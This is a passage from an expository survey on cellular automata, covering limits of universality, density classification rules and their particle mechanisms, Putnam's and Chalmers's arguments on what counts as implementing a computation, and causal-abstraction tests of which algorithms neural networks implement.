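This reply protects the Principle from individual counterexamples, but it also turns the Principle into a claim about how common universality is, for which there is little evidence. Riedel and Zenil searched systematically for block simulations between rules. They found that the average rule could simulate more of the others as the blocks became longer, and they concluded that universality is pervasive. But they call a rule intrinsically universal if it can simulate every rule in its own finite family, which is a weaker requirement than the usual one. Simulating many rules from a finite list also doesn't make an automaton Turing-complete unless one of those rules is. Cotler and colleagues consider it plausible that only a small or vanishing fraction of automata are locally universal as the number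 of states or the size of the neighbourhood grows, but this is also unproven.

### Typical starting configurations

Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence would not follow even if almost every complex rule were universal. Wolfram acknowledges that universality guarantees only that some starting configuration produces a sophisticated computation. The Principle also covers what an automaton does from typical simple starts, such as a single 1.

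Universality implies little about how an automaton behaves from starting rows that the encoder doesn't produce. For example, Rule 110 can be given a third state, "error", that spreads to any neighbouring cell. Cook's encoder never uses this state, so the new automaton is still universal. But if each cell of the starting row gets one of the three states at random, errors appear all along the row and soon cover it.

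Reversible automata are a less contrived example. If the cells of an infinite row start in independent, uniformly random states, their states remain independent and uniformly random after any number of steps. A Turing-complete reversible automaton therefore never develops order from such a row, though it can still carry out any computation when an encoder prepares the starting row.

Proofs of universality also assume that every cell always updates correctly. Noronha tested the simulation of Rule 110 by flipping cells at random. The pattern recovered from about 77% of the flips within a few steps. Each of the other flips created a pair of moving boundaries like those that form in random rows. Noronha estimates that a stretch of L blocks stays free of such boundaries only if the chance of a flip, per cell and step, is below about 0.16/L². For 10,000 blocks, which is fewer than Cook's construction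 needs for some very short word lists, that limit is less than two in a billion.

P-completeness has a similar limitation, because it concerns the hardest instances of a problem. A fast method might still predict Rule 110 correctly from most starting rows. *Book Review*, a 2002 assessment of Wolfram's book, points out that complexity theorists have proved that typical instances of several problems in cryptography are as hard as the worst ones. The review expresses doubt that the Principle offers more insight into these questions than the standard techniques of complexity theory.

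## Different ways for cellular automata to find a majority

Universality proofs concern rows that someone has prepared for a particular computation. To study how automata organise a computation from ordinary rows, researchers have given many of them the same simple task, density classification, which is to determine whether a row contains more 1s or more 0s.

In the standard version, the row is a ring of 149 two-state cells. A cell's neighbourhood is itself and the three cells on each side, so the local rule is a table with 2⁷ = 128 entries. Within 298 steps, twice the length of the ring, every cell must take whichever value, 0 or 1, was more common in the starting row, and then keep it. Since 149 is odd, there are no ties.

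An ordinary program can find the majority by simply counting the 1s, but a two-state cell cannot store the count. Information moves at most three cells per step, so a cell's state cannot depend on the opposite side of the ring until 25 steps have passed.

A rule's score is the fraction of random starting rows, usually out of 10,000, that it classifies correctly. Each cell is zero or one with equal chance, so the majority is usually narrow, which makes the task hard. About two-thirds of the rows contain between 69 and 80 ones. A rule that turns every row into all zeros scores 0.5.

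### Why local voting fails

The obvious rule gives each cell the majority state of its seven-cell neighbourhood. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996) found in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* that this rule scores 0 at finding the overall majority on rings of 149, 599 and 999 cells.

If each cell takes the majority state of its seven-cell neighbourhood, four adjacent cells in the same state never change, because each has all four in its neighbourhood. A ring of 149 cells in random states almost always contains such a block of 1s and another of 0s. Both blocks stay, so the ring never becomes uniform.

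Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no single two-state rule classifies every row correctly on every ring. Chau, Siu and Yan extend the result to more than two states in *One Dimensional nary Density Classification Using Two Cellular Automaton Rules*, with a short argument that builds on Land and Belew's.

A perfect rule could never turn a row with a majority of 0s into one with a majority of 1s. An automaton has no memory of earlier rows, so it would treat the new row like any other row of mostly 1s and end in the wrong state.

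It follows that the rule can never change the number of 1s. Suppose some short row gains a 1 in one step. We can place 100 copies of this row side by side, followed by a long block of 0s and a long block of 1s, with lengths chosen so that the 0s have a majority of one. In the next step, the copies gain 100 1s in total. The long blocks stay the same, because a perfect rule must leave uniform regions unchanged. Only cells near the three joins can behave differently, and there are at most 18 of these because each cell has three neighbours on each side. The whole row therefore gains at least 82 1s, and the majority changes. A row that loses a 1 leads to the same contradiction with 0 and 1 exchanged.

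But the task requires a row with a single 1 to become all 0s, and a rule that keeps the number of 1s constant can't do that, so no perfect rule exists.

This argument applies to rules that must work on rings of every size. On a ring of seven cells, local voting is perfect because every neighbourhood is the whole ring. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues) proves that rules with random updates can't be perfect on every ring either.

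### Expanding a large block

A group at the Santa Fe Institute used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution, to look for good but imperfect rules. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, describes 300 runs. Each run started with 100 random rule tables and lasted 100 generations. In each generation, the algorithm tested the tables on 100 starting rows, kept the best 20, and replaced each of the other 80 by combining parts of two survivors and changing a few entries at random.

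In 11 runs the best rules turned almost every row into the same uniform state, which is correct half the time. In 280 runs they expanded blocks of 1s or 0s. One of these rules expands any block of at least seven adjacent or nearly adjacent 1s until it fills the ring, and turns the whole ring to 0 if the starting row has no such block. Other rules do the same with blocks of 0s.

Only nine runs produced rules of a third kind, in which boundaries between regions move and collide. Crutchfield and colleagues call these boundaries particles. The two particle rules that they analysed in detail are called A and B here:

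| Rule | Score, 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local voting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expands blocks of eight or more 0s | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
| Expands blocks of seven or more 1s | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| Particle rule A | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Particle rule B | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.641 |

Block-expanding rules rely on the fact that a row with more 1s is more likely to contain a long block of them. This correlation is strong when the majority is large. The test rows used during the search had proportions of 1s spread evenly between 0 and 1, and block-expanding rules classified about 90% of them correctly.

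The correlation disappears on long rings. A random row averages one block of seven or more 1s per 256 cells, or about 0.6 blocks in 149 cells and 3.9 in 999. Nearly every row of 999 cells therefore contains such a block, whichever state has the majority, so the rule turns almost every row into all 1s and scores 0.5.

### How regions compete

The simplest particle rule is one that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand in 1978, known as GKL. They were studying reliable computation, not this task. In its mirror-image version, GKL changes a cell in only two cases:

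- A 0 becomes 1 if its first and third neighbours to the right are both 1.
- A 1 becomes 0 if its first and third neighbours to the left are both 0.

Space-time diagrams show 0s as white and 1s as black. Where a black region has a white region on its right, neither condition applies and the boundary stays where it is. The opposite boundary, with white on the left and black on the right, behaves differently:

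| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000000111111 |
| 1 | 000001011111 |
| 2 | 000010101111 |
| 3 | 000101010111 |

A checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s grows between the two regions, extending one cell into each at every step, so the smaller region disappears first. The larger region then spreads over the checkerboard.

Particle rule A works in nearly the same way, though the genetic algorithm found it without using GKL. Suppose a ring has one white region of 84 cells and one black region of 65. After 65 steps, the checkerboard is 130 cells wide and has replaced all the black cells and all but 19 of the white ones. White then advances into the checkerboard from the side where the black region disappeared, at three cells per step, the highest speed the neighbourhood allows. The checkerboard still grows by one cell per step on its other side, so overall it shrinks by two. After another 65 steps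 the whole ring is white, which is correct because most of the cells started white.

### Domains, particles and the filter

Most random rows break up into many regions, and their diagrams are harder to follow. Crutchfield and James Hanson had developed a method for finding and removing the regular parts of a diagram, leaving only the boundaries.

The regular parts are called domains. A domain is a pattern that a finite-state machine can recognise by reading one cell after another. The local rule must turn every row with the pattern into another row with the same pattern, and the pattern must be able to occur anywhere along the row. Particle rule A has three domains: all 0s, all 1s and the checkerboard.

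The filter combines the machines for the separate domains into one. It reads a row from left to right and outputs 0 as long as the cells fit the current domain. When a cell doesn't fit, it outputs 1 and switches to the machine for another domain. Filtering every row produces a second space-time diagram, which is 0 except where one domain meets another. A boundary counts as a particle if it stays narrow and keeps returning to the same form. Its velocity is the distance it moves before its form repeats, divided by the number of steps this takes.

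The domains are easy to see in rule A's diagrams, but not in those of every rule. Elementary Rule 18, for example, seems to produce random triangles. In its only domain, every second cell is 0 and the cells in between can be 0 or 1. The filter shows that the boundaries between regions of this domain move at random and disappear in pairs when they meet.

For particle rule A, the method gives six particles:

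| Particle | Left side | Right side | Motion per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | white | black | splits at once into γ and μ |
| β | black | white | none |
| γ | white | checkerboard | one cell left |
| μ | checkerboard | black | one cell right |
| δ | checkerboard | white | three cells left |
| η | black | checkerboard | three cells right |

Crutchfield and colleagues also list what happens when two of them collide:

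| Collision | Result |
|---|---|
| γ reaches β | η |
| μ reaches β | δ |
| η meets δ | β |
| η catches up with μ | both vanish, leaving black |
| δ catches up with γ | both vanish, leaving white |

Unlike the gliders in a Game of Life computer, rule A's particles form without a builder, from whatever random row the automaton starts with.

### A collision sequence that compares two lengths

Suppose that a white region of 24 cells lies directly to the left of a black region of 30. There is more black to the left of the pair and more white to the right. Reading from left to right, the boundaries are β, α and β. If α is at position 0, the first β is at −24 and the second at +30. Ignoring the width of the particles, the sequence is:

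| Step | Event | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | α splits into γ, moving left, and μ, moving right | 0 |
| 24 | γ reaches the first β, and the collision produces η, moving right | −24 |
| 30 | μ reaches the second β, and the collision produces δ, moving left | +30 |
| 36 | η and δ meet and produce a new β | +12 |

Everything between −24 and +12 is now black, and everything between +12 and +30 is white. The black area has grown from 30 cells to 36, and the white area has shrunk from 24 to 18. Black has gained six cells, which is the original difference between the two lengths.

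In general, if the white region has W cells and the black one has B, the new boundary forms at position 2(B − W). Black gains B − W cells, which is a loss if W is larger. This subtraction follows from the velocities alone. γ reaches its β after W steps and μ reaches its β after B steps, so the collision for the longer region happens |B − W| steps later. This delay determines where η and δ meet.

The sequence changes if one region is more than twice as long as the other. When B is more than 2W, η catches up with μ before μ reaches the second β. η and μ both vanish, and the white region disappears.

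The new β then collides with particles from further away. Many such comparisons happen at the same time, over longer and longer distances, until one colour fills the ring.

### Where the particle rules go wrong

The catalogue of particles also explains most of rule A's mistakes. Some happen before any particles form. The random row settles into domains in the first few steps, and the domains that cover the most cells can differ from the original majority. Crutchfield and colleagues show a row with 48% 1s that had 65 cells in black regions and 44 in white ones after eight steps. The particles then compared these regions correctly, so the rule gave the wrong answer for the original row.

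Other mistakes happen later. A small black region surrounded by white can lose to its neighbours before it affects the larger comparison, even when black has the majority overall. These mistakes are more frequent on longer rings, so the score falls from 0.775 to 0.728.

Particle rules A and B have corresponding particles and collisions, but they compare different quantities. Rule B has a striped domain, 011 repeated, in place of the checkerboard, and its boundaries move at unequal speeds. One boundary closes in on a black region at one cell per step, while the other closes in on a white region at half a cell per step. When a white region of length W and a black region of length B compete between two stable boundaries, white gains 2W − B cells, so the two are evenly matched when the black region is twice as long. In one test, a black region of 85 cells lost to a white region of 64.

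A rule can also combine two strategies. Crutchfield and colleagues traced rule A's ancestors through the run that produced it. On random rows with more 1s than 0s, the generation 13 ancestor formed the boundaries that expand blocks of 0s in 86% of cases. The generation 17 ancestor did so in 12% of cases and mostly relied on competition between regions in the rest.

The checkerboard appeared before it had any effect on the score. Crutchfield and colleagues found this by changing the table entries that maintain the checkerboard. The score of the generation 8 ancestor stayed at 0.5, while that of the generation 17 ancestor fell from 0.595 to 0.54. A pattern that is easy to see in a diagram may therefore contribute nothing to the task.

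### Predicting scores from particles alone

If the particles carry out the computation, a model made up only of particles should succeed about as often as the automaton. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998) tested this in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, using ten rules from two runs of the genetic algorithm. Five were successive rules for density classification, and the other five were for synchronisation, in which all the cells must end up switching between 0 and 1 together, whatever the starting row.

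The model uses a catalogue of domains, particles and collisions instead of cells. It also includes the frequencies at which particles occur at the condensation time, the first moment when the whole row consists of domains and particles. Hordijk and colleagues measured these frequencies on 10,000 random rows for each rule.

The model starts with particles placed at random around a ring according to the measured frequencies. It calculates from their velocities which two will collide first, replaces them with the result of the collision, and repeats this until no particles remain or time runs out. If all the particles have vanished, the remaining domain gives the answer.

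| Rule | Automaton's score | Particle model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Density 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| Density 2 | 0.5145 | 0.5291 |
| Density 3 | 0.5487 | 0.5405 |
| Density 4 | 0.6923 | 0.7447 |
| Density 5 | 0.7702 | 0.7689 |
| Synchronising 1 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Synchronising 2 | 0.3161 | 0.3316 |
| Synchronising 3 | 0.5063 | 0.4923 |
| Synchronising 4 | 0.9991 | 0.9655 |
| Synchronising 5 | 1.0000 | 0.9596 |

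The best density rule is almost identical to particle rule A, and the model's predicted score for it is off by only 0.0013. The model's worst prediction is for the fourth density rule, which it scores 0.05 too high.

Hordijk and colleagues made five simplifications. The first is to ignore everything before the condensation time except its effect on the particle frequencies. This causes the large error for the fourth density rule. According to Crutchfield and colleagues, that rule sometimes produces an additional domain, missing from the catalogue, which lasts a long time before it disappears. The measured condensation time is then too late, so the model covers only the end of the run, after the difficult part is over.

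The model also treats particles as having no width and collisions as taking no time. Crutchfield and colleagues attribute small errors in the predictions to these two assumptions. It also assumes that only two particles can collide at once, and neither paper gives a separate figure for how much this reduces the predictions' accuracy.

The last simplification is to ignore how two colliding particles are aligned. When the result of a collision depends on the alignment, the model picks one of the possible results at random, with the frequencies found in the automaton. This makes no difference for the density rules, where every collision has only one result. But for the best synchronising rule, one type of collision produces two new particles 84% of the time and a single different one 16% of the time, depending on the alignment.

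The best synchronising rule never failed in the tests, while its model failed about 4% of the time. Part of the difference comes from a zigzag domain that repeats every four cells. This domain can't fill a ring of 149 cells, because 149 is not a multiple of four. The model has no cells, so it lacks this restriction. Its particles can all vanish and leave the zigzag everywhere, which counts as a failure.

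These results are good evidence that the particles account for how often the rules succeed. They are weaker evidence about individual rows, because the model starts from particles placed at random, not from the particles in a row that the automaton has processed. The model and the automaton could have the same score and still fail in different cases. A stricter test would take the particles from a particular row at its condensation time and check whether the model and the automaton give the same answer.

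### Changing the required output

The impossibility proof assumes that all cells must end in the same state. Capcarrere, Sipper and Tomassini (1996) dropped this requirement in *Two-state, r = 1 Cellular Automaton that Classifies Density* and found a perfect solution among the elementary rules.

Their solution is Rule 184, a simple traffic model in which 1s are cars and 0s are empty spaces. At each step, every car with an empty space on its right moves into it, and the others stay in place. On a ring of N cells, the answer appears after at most N/2 steps, rounded up, which is 75 for 149 cells. The ring then contains at least one pair 11 and no pair 00 if 1s were in the majority, and the reverse if 0s were.

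Under Rule 184, pairs of 0s move right through a background of alternating 0s and 1s, pairs of 1s move left, and they cancel when they meet. On any ring, the number of 11 pairs minus the number of 00 pairs equals the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. Rule 184 never changes the number of 1s, so this difference stays the same. In the end, only the majority's surplus pairs remain.

Fukś, in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, recovers the original output by running Rule 184 first and then Rule 232, in which each cell takes the majority state of itself and its two immediate neighbours. This is how the method works on a ring of seven cells with four 1s:

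| Step | Rule applied | Row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0111001 |
| 1 | 184 | 1110100 |
| 2 | 184 | 1101010 |
| 3 | 232 | 1110101 |
| 4 | 232 | 1111011 |
| 5 | 232 | 1111111 |

Local voting fails on random rows because blocks of both states survive. After Rule 184 has run, only one state still occupies adjacent cells, so local voting can spread that state through the alternating background. On a ring of 149 cells, the method takes 73 steps of Rule 184 followed by 74 of Rule 232.

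This method does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns a single rule. Something outside the automaton has to count the steps and change the rule at the right moment. Fukś notes in *Solving Two-dimensional Density Classification Problem with Two Probabilistic Cellular Automata* that the method does not extend easily to two dimensions.

An ordinary program that counts the 1s gives the same answer as Fukś's two rules for every row of 149 cells. The program uses a counter, while the two rules use pairs that move and cancel, so the same function has two very different implementations. Block-expanding rules and particle rules can't be compared as exactly, because they make different mistakes and so compute different functions.

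Capcarrère and Sipper (2001), in *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata*, proved that a perfect classifier must keep the number of 1s constant, whatever form its output takes. GKL changes this number, so it cannot be a perfect classifier, however its output is read.

As with universality, a definition that allows any output has to limit the decoder, or a rule that never changes anything would count as a perfect classifier. Capcarrère and Sipper exclude this case by requiring that the final row let one "effectively distinguish" the two majorities, though they admit the phrase is not mathematically exact. Rule 184 meets any reasonable version of the requirement because its decoder only has to find two adjacent cells in the same state. This takes a small, fixed amount of memory, while the memory needed to count the 1s grows with the length of the row.

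Other changes to the task also make it easier. *Stochastic Cellular Automata Solve the Density Classification Problem with an Arbitrary Precision* presents a rule with random updates that can be made as accurate as desired, but not perfect. Bušić and colleagues consider infinite grids, where each cell starts as 1 with probability p and the automaton must determine whether p is more than one half. In two dimensions, a majority vote among a cell and its four nearest neighbours fails because a square of four 1s surrounded by 0s never changes. They can solve the task by instead taking the vote among the cell, the one above it and the one to its right, since every finite island of the minority state eventually disappears. For a single infinite row, they could only suggest candidate rules and test them in simulations.

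### Comparing the rule tables

These automata can also be described without particles. In *Schema Redescription in Cellular Automata*, Marques-Pita and Rocha (2011) remove everything redundant from the rule table by merging entries with the same output. In the merged entries, one symbol marks cells whose state makes no difference, and another marks groups of cells whose states can be swapped without changing the output.

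GP is a rule that researchers found by genetic programming, a method that evolves small programs. Its score of 0.822 is close to GKL's 0.815, but the two rules' space-time diagrams look very different. GKL has three domains, which allow six kinds of boundary. GP has at least ten, which would allow 90.

The shortened tables are much more alike. In mirror-image GKL, a 0 becomes 1 if its first and third neighbours to the right are both 1. In GP, a 0 becomes 1 if its third neighbour to the right is 1 and so is at least one of the first neighbour to the right, the first to the left and the third to the left. The conditions for turning a 1 into a 0 are the same, but with left and right swapped and 0 and 1 swapped. GP therefore makes every change that mirror-image GKL does, and some others.

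Marques-Pita and Rocha conclude that many of GP's domains are redundant. They point to collisions from which particles seem to emerge with the same velocities as before, and to conditions that leave out so many cells that separate patterns can pass through each other. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the additional domains and checking whether the score changed, which is how Crutchfield and colleagues tested the checkerboard. They also argue that researchers have paid too much attention to large-scale patterns and too little to local rules.

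The particle catalogue probably exaggerates the difference between GKL and GP. Rule tables can make rules look more alike than they are. Rule A's ancestors from generations 17 and 18 have different outputs for only three of the 128 neighbourhoods, while GKL and GP differ in 24. Yet those three changes stop the boundary between black and white from drifting one cell to the right every three steps. The later rule can therefore compare regions fairly, and it scores 0.691, compared with 0.595 for the earlier one.

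Two rules with similar scores can take different amounts of time. *Simply modified GKL density classifiers that reach consensus faster* (2019) describes variants of GKL that still use only three cells at a time but take them from a wider neighbourhood. They classify about as well as GKL, and some reach a uniform state more than twice as fast.

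## When a system counts as carrying out a particular algorithm

The claim that a majority rule compares the lengths of neighbouring regions is about the algorithm it uses, as well as the function it computes. Whether the claim is true depends on which ways of matching the system's states to the algorithm's states are allowed. According to an argument from 1988, if every way is allowed, even a rock carries out every finite program. Researchers trying to learn which algorithms neural networks have learned now face a mathematical version of this problem.

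### Putnam's rock

In its simplest form, a finite automaton has a finite number of states, a table that gives the successor of each, and no input. A ring of cells running Rule 110 is an example, if one counts each configuration of the ring as a single state. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every automaton of this kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument:

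1. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from some natural clock always reaches it.
2. A system implements an automaton for a period if some mapping turns its physical states into the automaton's states, and each physical state causes one that maps to the correct successor.
3. Take the rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and group together all the exact states it passes through in each minute. This gives seven groups, s₁ to s₇. By step 1, they don't overlap.
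4. Choose an automaton and label the groups with its successive states. If the automaton alternates between A and B, then s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ count as A, and the others as B.
5. The laws of physics, together with the influences on the rock from outside, determine each state from the one before. The rock's being in a state labelled A therefore causes it to enter one labelled B, and vice versa.

The same seven groups can also carry the labels of a six-cell ring running Rule 110:

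| Minute starting | Rock | Alternating automaton | Rule 110 on a ring of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | 000010 |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | 000110 |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | 001110 |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | 011010 |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | 111110 |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | 100011 |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | 100110 |

As with the shift automaton, someone has to run the program in advance to know which labels to use.

Putnam makes a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, because one can't label inputs and outputs arbitrarily. He argues that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. If so, the automata a system implements would depend only on the function it computes, not on its internal organisation. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that always prints 0, and another that works out whether its input is prime and then prints 0 in either case.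 On Putnam's view, anything that implements the first also implements the second.

John Searle makes a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 2002), the text of a lecture first published in 1990. He argues that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation, requiring causal relations between the program's states, could probably block this conclusion. But he thinks a deeper problem would remain. In his view, 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass, so a physical state is computational only if somebody interprets it that way.

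### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that the rock went through the right sequence only once. He argues that a real implementation must also be able to make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't occur.

The rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, if its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have entered a state with no label. Putnam's fifth step obscures this because it uses information about outside influences during the next minute, which isn't part of the rock's present state. Second, Putnam's mapping gives no physical counterpart to the configurations the automaton didn't visit. The table above uses only seven of the 64 configurations of a six-cell ring, but Rule 110 also determines what would follow each of the other 57.

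Chalmers shows that a small addition to the rock answers both objections. Suppose the system contains a clock, which reliably goes through an endless sequence of different states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, the clock's states are labelled as before. When it is at 2, they are labelled as a run from a configuration not yet used, and so on until every configuration has a counterpart. All the transitions are now reliable, including those that never happen. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without input. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to be interesting, since they can only follow fixed sequences that end in cycles.

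An automaton that takes inputs can go through different sequences of states depending on those inputs, while a clock goes through the same sequence regardless. But the same trick works for a system that keeps a record of every input it has received, if we label each possible record with the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. The machine that always prints 0 then implements the prime tester, provided that it also has a dial and keeps such a record.

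Chalmers's solution is to treat a state as a list of components, each with its own rule for changing. He calls this kind of system a combinatorial-state automaton. Cellular automata are an example, with cells as the components. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and each region must respond correctly to every combination of states in the others. In Rule 110, for example, if someone changed the region for a cell's right-hand neighbour from 0 to 1, the cell's own region would have to respond as the rule table requires. Labelling the states of a clock or a record as wholes does not provide separate regions that respond to one another in this way.

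### What the reply leaves open

Some false implementations still satisfy Chalmers's conditions. Suppose that at every step each region stores a complete record of what all the regions contained. Each region then has enough information for someone to label it correctly. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer. No real system could store records that long, but Chalmers thinks such a system shouldn't count as an implementation even if it were possible. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition, but he doesn't work out what "uniform" would mean.

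The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves a variable from one place to another as space becomes free. But if any property of the whole system could count as a component, the conditions would be no stronger than those for automata without parts. Chalmers leaves open how far one can relax the requirement.

Chalmers accepts that a system can implement many automata at once, as a computer can run two programs, and considers this harmless as long as the system doesn't implement all of them. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories designed to avoid Putnam's conclusion still allow the weaker conclusion that a physically possible system could implement several different complex automata at the same time.

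Chalmers replies to Searle that people may choose how to describe a system, but whether the system satisfies that description is a matter of fact. The wall would almost certainly fail the test for Wordstar, because its molecules wouldn't respond correctly to changes.

*Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, 2026) rules out arbitrary labels with an equation like the one for block simulation, with a labelling of physical states in place of the projection. It also requires that different abstract states correspond to clearly separated sets of physical states, and that the transitions survive noise. The rock fails because small disturbances could change the sequence of states it passes through. However, a reliable digital clock with a dial seems able to meet these conditions for any automaton without input, so they do not replace Chalmers's requirement about parts.

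### Two circuits for one function

Causal abstraction turns Chalmers's demand for correct responses to change into a test that researchers can run. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task from psychology. A participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs match. They match if both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones. For example, two stars match two moons, and a star and a moon match a smile and a frown, but two stars don't match a smile and a frown.

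In the simplest version there are four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. Here are two circuits that give the correct answer for all 16 combinations:

| Circuit | First inner variable | Second inner variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ | B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄ | 1 if B₁ = B₂ |
| Direct | D₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ | D₂ is 1 if the pairs match, worked out from all four inputs | copies D₂ |

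No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. An intervention can: it fixes a variable at some value, whatever its own function would have given, and lets the rest of the circuit run as usual. In an interchange intervention, that value is the one the variable takes on a different input. For example, we can run each circuit on 1100, but give its first inner variable the value it has on 1000:

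| Run | B₁, B₂, output | D₁, D₂, output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1100 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Input 1000 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Input 1100 with the first inner variable from 1000 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

The pairwise circuit now behaves as if the first pair were different, and its output changes. The direct circuit's output stays the same because the circuit doesn't use D₁, even though D₁ contains correct information about the first pair.

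The general definition compares a detailed system L with an algorithm H. Let τ translate the values of L's variables into values of H's variables, and let ω(i) be the intervention on H that corresponds to an intervention i on L. Then H is an abstraction of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every permitted intervention i,

where Run gives the values of all the variables after the intervention. The simulation equation for automata has a similar form, but it applies only to undisturbed runs.

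*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't determine which part of L stands for which variable of H. Constructive abstraction also requires each variable of H to have its own group of variables in L. The groups can't overlap, and each group's values must determine the value of its variable in H. This is close to Chalmers's condition that every component has its own region.

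Geiger and colleagues constructed a small neural network that meets this requirement. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each holding a number calculated from the numbers in the layer before. In this network, one neuron holds A₁ − A₂ and another holds A₂ − A₁, with any negative result replaced by 0. These two numbers are equal only if A₁ = A₂, so together the two neurons stand for B₁. Another two neurons do the same for B₂.

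Networks that learn from examples rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the matching task and found no separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂. They then applied a rotation, which replaces the individual activations of a layer with weighted sums of them, much as turning the axes of a graph gives the same points new coordinates. They found separate groups of these sums for B₁ and B₂, and the network passed the intervention tests when they exchanged the sums between inputs.

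The rotation is an example of a translation, a one-to-one redescription of the system. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. Under their definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system.

The choice of class matters even for the two circuits. Suppose B₁ is defined as D₁ in the direct circuit, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. The direct circuit's values then translate exactly into the pairwise circuit's. But setting B₁ to 0 requires fixing D₁ at 0 and giving D₂ a new function, which outputs 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. If such changes are allowed, the direct circuit implements the pairwise algorithm.

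### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if all translations are allowed, a network implements every algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs one after another, as one can with sentences.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
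- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in suitable layers, to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The proof builds the translation one layer at a time. Since a layer's activations identify the input, the translation can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have and put it in one coordinate. The spare coordinates keep the information about the input and the earlier variables. If an intervention changes the variable, the translation back to activations can produce a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm would now give. The network's activations thus play the same role as the record of inputs in Chalmers's example, while the translation contains the algorithm.

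The theorem shows only that such a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer can find one. They used distributed alignment search, which trains the translation to make the network and the algorithm agree under interventions. Its score, the interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of new interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

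On the matching task, rotations worked well in the network's early layers but much less well in the third, which might suggest that the network compares the pairs early on. This difference between layers disappeared with flexible non-linear translations, which scored almost perfectly in every layer. They also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

The second task used language models from the Pythia series, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model must continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Only the two larger models learned the task. With non-linear translations, however, the accuracy was 100% for models of every size before any training. The untrained models can't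 do the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so the ability to choose the right name must have come from the translation.

The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer translation scored almost perfectly from the start of training onward. Translations with one or two layers also reached perfect scores as training went on. The accuracy of linear translations rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

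This suggests that training makes the algorithm's variable easier to find, so a simple translation is better evidence than a complicated one. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even these simple translations may have learned part of the task. Earlier researchers had a similar problem with probes, which are small networks trained to extract information from larger ones. A powerful probe can learn the answers itself, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

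### Which mappings to permit

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and describe it as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments. They consider limiting translations to "natural" ones, or requiring an independent account of what the system's states represent. But they note that such limits need a justification beyond the usual aims of causal explanation, which are to control a system and to predict what would happen if something were different. Even a very contrived translation meets those aims, because it gives precise control of the network through the algorithm's variables, each of which can be changed independently.

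They therefore keep the broad definition of implementation but say that some implementations explain little. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning, not just to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Suppose a child can solve the matching task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she uses the pairwise algorithm, she should be able to match a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows straight away, because she only has to judge whether the arrows are the same. An implementation that exists only under a contrived translation supports no such prediction.

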